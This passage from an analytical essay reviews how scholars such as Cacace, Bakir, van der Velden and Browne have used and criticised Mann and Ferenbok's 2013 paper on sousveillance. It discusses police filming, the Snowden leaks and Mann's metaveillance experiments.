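Cacace directs her main objection at the 2003 paper on the shop performances, in which Mann and his colleagues proposed holding up a mirror to organisations. She argues that the police have "non-optical authority", meaning power that comes from state-issued badges and weapons rather than from images. An officer who loses the public's good opinion still has a gun and the right to make arrests, whereas a celebrity who loses it loses nearly everything. Her objection would therefore hold even if every act of police violence were on film. At best, a video may persuade people to vote differently or become evidence in a trial whose terms the state sets.

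Even as evidence, a recording can help either side. Cacace cites Ethan Zuckerman, who reviewed the research and concluded that recordings had supported officers' claims of "reasonable fear" as much as they had shown officers' guilt. A viewer watching in slow motion may see that the dead person's hands were up, while a viewer who trusts the police and watches at full speed may see confusion and a split-second decision the officer had to make.

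Floyd's case partly answers this objection. A bystander's video helped the state's own courts convict one of its officers, and the police chief's testimony suggests that the department cared what the public thought of it. But prosecutors and a jury still had to act, which is Cacace's point. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the 2013 abstract's hopeful claim that sousveillance "can now" balance corruption. It applies much less to page 30, where Mann and Ferenbok say the balance depends on how easily people can enact change.

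Cacace still recommends sousveillance against power that does depend on images. Her example is from Austin, Texas, where the police department posted a photograph in June 2020, after officers had injured protesters, of thank-you notes it said it had received. People online noticed that the notes were all in the same handwriting and had no stamps. The department gave inconsistent explanations, and *Texas Monthly* used an open records request to get pictures of many of the cards, which looked even more suspicious. People could question the department's claim without filming the police, because the department had published the photograph itself and the law let a magazine request more.

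Filming can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Cacace writes that videos of police killings may make white Americans more aware of racism, but traumatize Black viewers who already know about it. During the 2020 protests, many people warned against posting footage of the crowds because the police could use it far more easily than other citizens could.

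## How have other writers cited and used the paper?

Bakir's 2015 article applies the paper unusually closely, using Mann and Ferenbok's description of a balanced society as a test of what happened after Edward Snowden's leaks. Bakir argues that the leaks revealed sousveillance serving surveillance, as it does when police search protesters' own footage for suspects, but on a far larger scale. Other writers have used the paper more lightly, citing it for the idea of sousveillance or as an example of an optimism they don't share.

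### Two years after Snowden

According to the leaked files, the US National Security Agency used a programme called PRISM to collect data from the servers of nine internet services, including Google, Facebook and Skype. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, tapped fibre-optic cables that bring 10 to 25 per cent of the world's internet traffic into British territory. The agencies took the content of messages and metadata, such as who contacted whom, when and from where.

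Mann and Ferenbok expected a balanced system to have four features: innovations, participatory projects, whistle-blower protection and public debate. Bakir examined how these had fared in the United States and Britain by 2015, using official reviews, public statements by the agencies, companies and campaigners, and the accounts of journalists who had published the leaks.

Innovations did best. In September 2014 Apple and Google moved towards encrypting new phones by default, in a way the companies could not undo. WhatsApp announced end-to-end encryption two months later. Intelligence agencies complained that the internet was "going dark", which suggests the change mattered to them. Bakir notes that the companies also had a commercial motive, since trade bodies expected the leaks to cost the American cloud industry $35 billion over three years.

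Participatory projects are harder to judge. The official reviews consulted campaigners and companies alongside the usual oversight bodies, but these groups didn't always have much influence. Three British groups told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that they would oppose bulk collection even if it had prevented terrorist attacks, and the committee took the opposite view. A separate review by the lawyer David Anderson was more receptive and accepted that legal limits might sometimes let bad things happen. Bakir first says it is "less clear" how participation had fared, then ranks it with innovation as one of the two strongest areas. That ranking seems generous, especially given that Britain later kept bulk collection in its Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, though the act gave judges a role in approving warrants.

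Bakir found much less progress on whistle-blowers. The United States charged Snowden under the Espionage Act of 1917 within weeks of the first stories. Because he had gone to journalists rather than an inspector general or an authorised member of Congress, he lacked even the limited protection that official whistle-blowers get. The Obama administration had indicted seven other officials for leaking, while all earlier administrations together had prosecuted three people. A presidential review group recommended closer vetting of staff and a new place to take privacy complaints, but it did not recommend protecting people who go to the press.

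Public debate was the other weak area, even though the leaks had started one. In Britain most newspapers barely covered the story at first, and later coverage tended to follow politicians who defended the agencies. In July 2013 *The Guardian*'s staff had to smash their hard drives under GCHQ's guidance, although copies existed in New York, Brazil and Berlin. The newspaper had shared its files with *The New York Times* to get the protection of American law.

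This part of the study is a problem for Mann and Ferenbok's claim about critical mass, which assumes that people can distribute recordings themselves. The journalist Glenn Greenwald, who worked with Snowden, said the reporters had considered avoiding the mainstream press but found they needed its editors, security experts and lawyers. The legal fees ran to millions of dollars. Bakir doubts that Snowden would have drawn similar attention by posting the files online alone.

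Bakir concludes that society was "still a long way from achieving equiveillance". This is convincing, though the test has no scale and so can't measure the distance. Some of the richest companies in the world also do best on the test, and it is odd to count their actions as change from below. Governments can also put pressure on such companies. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after the government had reportedly demanded access.

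Encryption also moves towards a balance by reducing surveillance, whereas Mann and Ferenbok proposed increasing sousveillance. If the restaurant in Mann's example, with eight ceiling cameras and two customers' cameras, removes six of its own, the McVeillance ratio falls from 4 to 1, but nobody can see more of the management than before. Similarly, an encrypted phone hides its owner from GCHQ without revealing anything about GCHQ.

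Mann and Ferenbok could answer that one disclosure did change the law. In June 2015 Congress restricted the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, though not of foreigners', after an oversight board found it illegal and of minimal value. This was a real success for watching from below, but Mann and Ferenbok's balance requires that people need only "marginal" power to bring about change. This change depended on a contractor who had access to secret files and was willing to end up stranded in Russia.

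### When filming feeds the watchers

Bakir's larger objection is that sousveillance and surveillance may not be separate flows. Mann's theory grew out of the panopticon, which has a single observer. In 2000, the sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson proposed a different model, the "surveillant assemblage", in which many unconnected systems record fragments of a person's life, such as purchases and journeys. Computers then combine the fragments into a "data double" that companies or officials can act on.

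Bakir thinks that Snowden's files show companies building up a stock of data that the state draws on to watch and discipline people. Much of this data is what people have recorded about themselves and each other, so Bakir calls the arrangement the "veillant panoptic assemblage".

Suppose a woman films an officer hitting somebody and uploads the video. The platform then holds the video and probably a record of her account, her phone and the time. An intelligence agency with access to the platform's servers, or to the cable leading to them, can get all of this, so by showing the public what the officer did, she may also give the state information about herself. Bakir gives the real example of the Obama administration using journalists' personal emails to identify their sources, which made officials reluctant to discuss even unclassified matters with reporters.

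Recordings made by people in power can also become evidence against the institution they serve, as happened at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Military police there photographed their own part in the torture of prisoners and shared the pictures with each other, and somebody leaked them to the press.

The veillance plane has trouble with such flows because it treats the two amounts as independent. Bakir offers no formula, but the restaurant shows what goes wrong. Let it have eight surveillance cameras and forty customers filming on their phones, and let the authorities be able to obtain a fraction *f* of the customers' recordings. If each recording they obtain counts as one more surveillance camera, the ratio is

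M = (8 + 40*f*) / 40 = 0.2 + *f*

If the authorities can get nothing, the ratio is 0.2 and the customers are far ahead, but if they can get everything, it is 1.2 and surveillance leads. Adding customers doesn't solve this, because with *s* of them the ratio is 8/*s* + *f*, which never falls below *f*. If *f* is 1, the surveillance side is always eight cameras ahead.

This sum is too harsh on Mann and Ferenbok because it equates a copy of somebody's video with a camera that the authorities can point where they like. A video of an officer hitting a man still shows the blow even if an intelligence agency has a copy. Darnella Frazier's recording of George Floyd's death would have contradicted the police statement no matter who else stored it.

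The person who made the recording is more likely to be harmed. Bakir argued in 2010 that people who watch the powerful need anonymity for the practice to become established, and bulk collection makes anonymity hard to keep. Employers can also punish workers who watch them. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, describes ride-hailing drivers who track discrepancies in their pay and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who collect information about the people who set them tasks. These workers risk losing their place on the platform and the income it provides.

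Univeillance offers a partial remedy. Encryption can protect a recording on its way to a journalist, but it can't keep secret a video meant for everyone to see, though it may still help hide who filmed it.

### Seeing is not yet knowing

Van der Velden (2018) disagrees most sharply with the paper's optimism, in a University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis about how activists expose surveillance. *Surveillance as public matter* places Mann and Ferenbok's paper among the "optimistic stories" about such activism, in contrast to work that finds little effect on the system as a whole. Van der Velden objects that writers on sousveillance tend to assume that making surveillance visible is enough.

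The argument goes back to Bentham's panopticon, whose tower the sociologist Bart Simon compared to a microscope. To learn anything from looking at a cell, a scientist has to cut a section, fix it and compare it with others. A prison governor likewise needs files and categories to learn anything from watching inmates. Van der Velden asks what the equivalent is for people who watch from below, and how a single recording becomes a fact about a system.

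One of the thesis's cases is InformaCam, an app that attaches information about nearby phone masts, wifi networks and movement to a video, so that activists can show where and when they filmed it. The app makes one version with little of this data, for sharing, and another with much more, for encrypted storage. It uses metadata, which makes bulk surveillance so revealing, to make a witness more credible. But it also makes Bakir's worry more serious, because the authorities would learn a great deal about the witness if they got hold of the fuller version.

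Another case involves Ghostery, a browser tool that shows people which outside companies are tracking them on a web page. In 2012 researchers used it on a register of 1,110 Dutch government websites and mapped the trackers they found. The map shows patterns that no single visitor would have noticed, such as two forensic science sites sharing trackers from Google Analytics and WebTrends. Mapping trackers this way is a form of watching from below that counting cameras would miss.

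Van der Velden's criticism fits the wider literature better than it fits the 2013 paper. The thesis cites page 29 for the claim that sousveillance is a counterforce. But Mann and Ferenbok already answer the charge that they think visibility is enough with their condition about change from below. Their answer to the question about method is much weaker. Van der Velden makes an exception for Mann's own practice, since Mann wore different cameras for decades and compared how people reacted.

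### Cameras as theatre

Stahl and Kaempf include the 2013 paper in the reference list of *Sousveilling the Global War on Terror*, their 2019 article in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*, but they are interested in filming as a public performance, which the veillance plane leaves out. In their view, filming the state challenges its claim to be the only one watching, whether or not the picture ever becomes evidence.

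*Reversing the Surveillance State's Gaze*, an extract from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes a 2016 British Transport Police poster. In the poster, a shadowy figure photographs a CCTV camera with a phone, and a woman visible on a CCTV monitor notices the suspicious behaviour. The woman is presented as a good citizen who accepts surveillance and helps with it, while the person who looks back at the camera is a suspect. This is close to McVeillance, but it goes further than a ban on photography because the police ask other passengers to enforce the rule.

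Stahl and Kaempf draw their theory mainly from an article Mann published in 1998, before he had the word "sousveillance". They extend it to artists and activists who respond to military drones. Apple rejected an app that tracked American drone strikes, and New York police arrested an artist, Essam, who had put up mock advertisements for police drones. Stahl and Kaempf take such reactions as a sign that watching the watchers has political force. The reactions show that somebody objected, but a company may reject an app for reasons that have little to do with state power. Neither case shows that the drones' operators changed anything.

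### Which Mann?

Mann's terms are used more widely than his paper with Ferenbok is cited. *Accountability Capture* (2025), an article on record-keeping about AI systems, uses "undersight", which appears in the abstract of Mann and Ferenbok's paper, but credits the 2003 article on the shop performances. It also makes a point like Bakir's, that records meant to hold an organisation to account can expose the people who use its products. Snyder (2020), in a study of counter-surveillance in Baltimore, cites a separate 2013 essay by Mann for the idea of a society with total surveillance and total sousveillance.

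Simone Browne's book *Dark Matters* (2015) changes the concept of sousveillance. Greene, in *Digital Dark Matters*, describes Browne's "dark sousveillance" as a revision of Mann's term, which is a decade older than the paper with Ferenbok. Dark sousveillance covers Black people's resistance to racist surveillance since slavery, and the knowledge that comes from that resistance. For example, people escaping slavery used aliases, costumes and forged papers to avoid capture. Mann's compass classes hiding from a watcher as opposition to surveillance, whereas sousveillance requires watching back. Browne's term combines the two, which makes sense because people had to understand how slave-catchers identified them in order to get past them.

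### From politics to physics

Mann's own 2016 article does not cite the 2013 paper with Ferenbok, and credits the compass to his solo essay. It introduces the term "metaveillance" for the sensing of sensors and of their capacity to sense. Mann wanted a way to show what surveillance cameras hidden inside streetlights and dark domes can see.

His demonstration with a microphone is the easiest to follow. A loudspeaker plays a steady tone while it moves towards the microphone. The sound arriving from a distance *x* is cos(ω*t* − *kx*), where *t* is time, ω sets the pitch and *k* depends on the pitch and the speed of sound. The apparatus multiplies the microphone's signal by the original tone:

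cos(ω*t* − *kx*) · cos(ω*t*) = ½ cos(2ω*t* − *kx*) + ½ cos(*kx*)

The first term on the right has twice the original frequency, and a filter removes it. The second does not contain *t*, so it depends only on position. A row of lights displays the second term's value as the apparatus moves, and a long-exposure camera records a wave that seems to stand still in the air in front of the microphone. In one run, Mann used a tone of 10,050 cycles per second and counted 11 cycles over 15 inches, which gives a speed of sound of about 348 metres per second, within about half a per cent of the theoretical value.

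The agreement confirms that the lights trace a real sound wave, but it doesn't show who is listening or what they do with the recording. Mann reports using a wrist-worn version to find a listening device inside a stuffed toy, and related equipment lights up wherever it is in a surveillance camera's view. A customer in one of the shops from 2001 could have used this equipment to find out whether a ceiling dome held a working camera, but would still have had to ask the manager to find out who had ordered it.

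The same article stretches "sousveillance" to cover a person's ability to sense what a machine is doing. Mann's example of a machine that makes this difficult is an art installation, a light switch that takes three to five seconds to respond and doesn't respond at all to about one press in ten. People press it again and turn the light back off. The switch is infuriating, but it has no authority over anyone, so this use of the word leaves out the difference in power that Mann and Ferenbok put at the centre of their paper.
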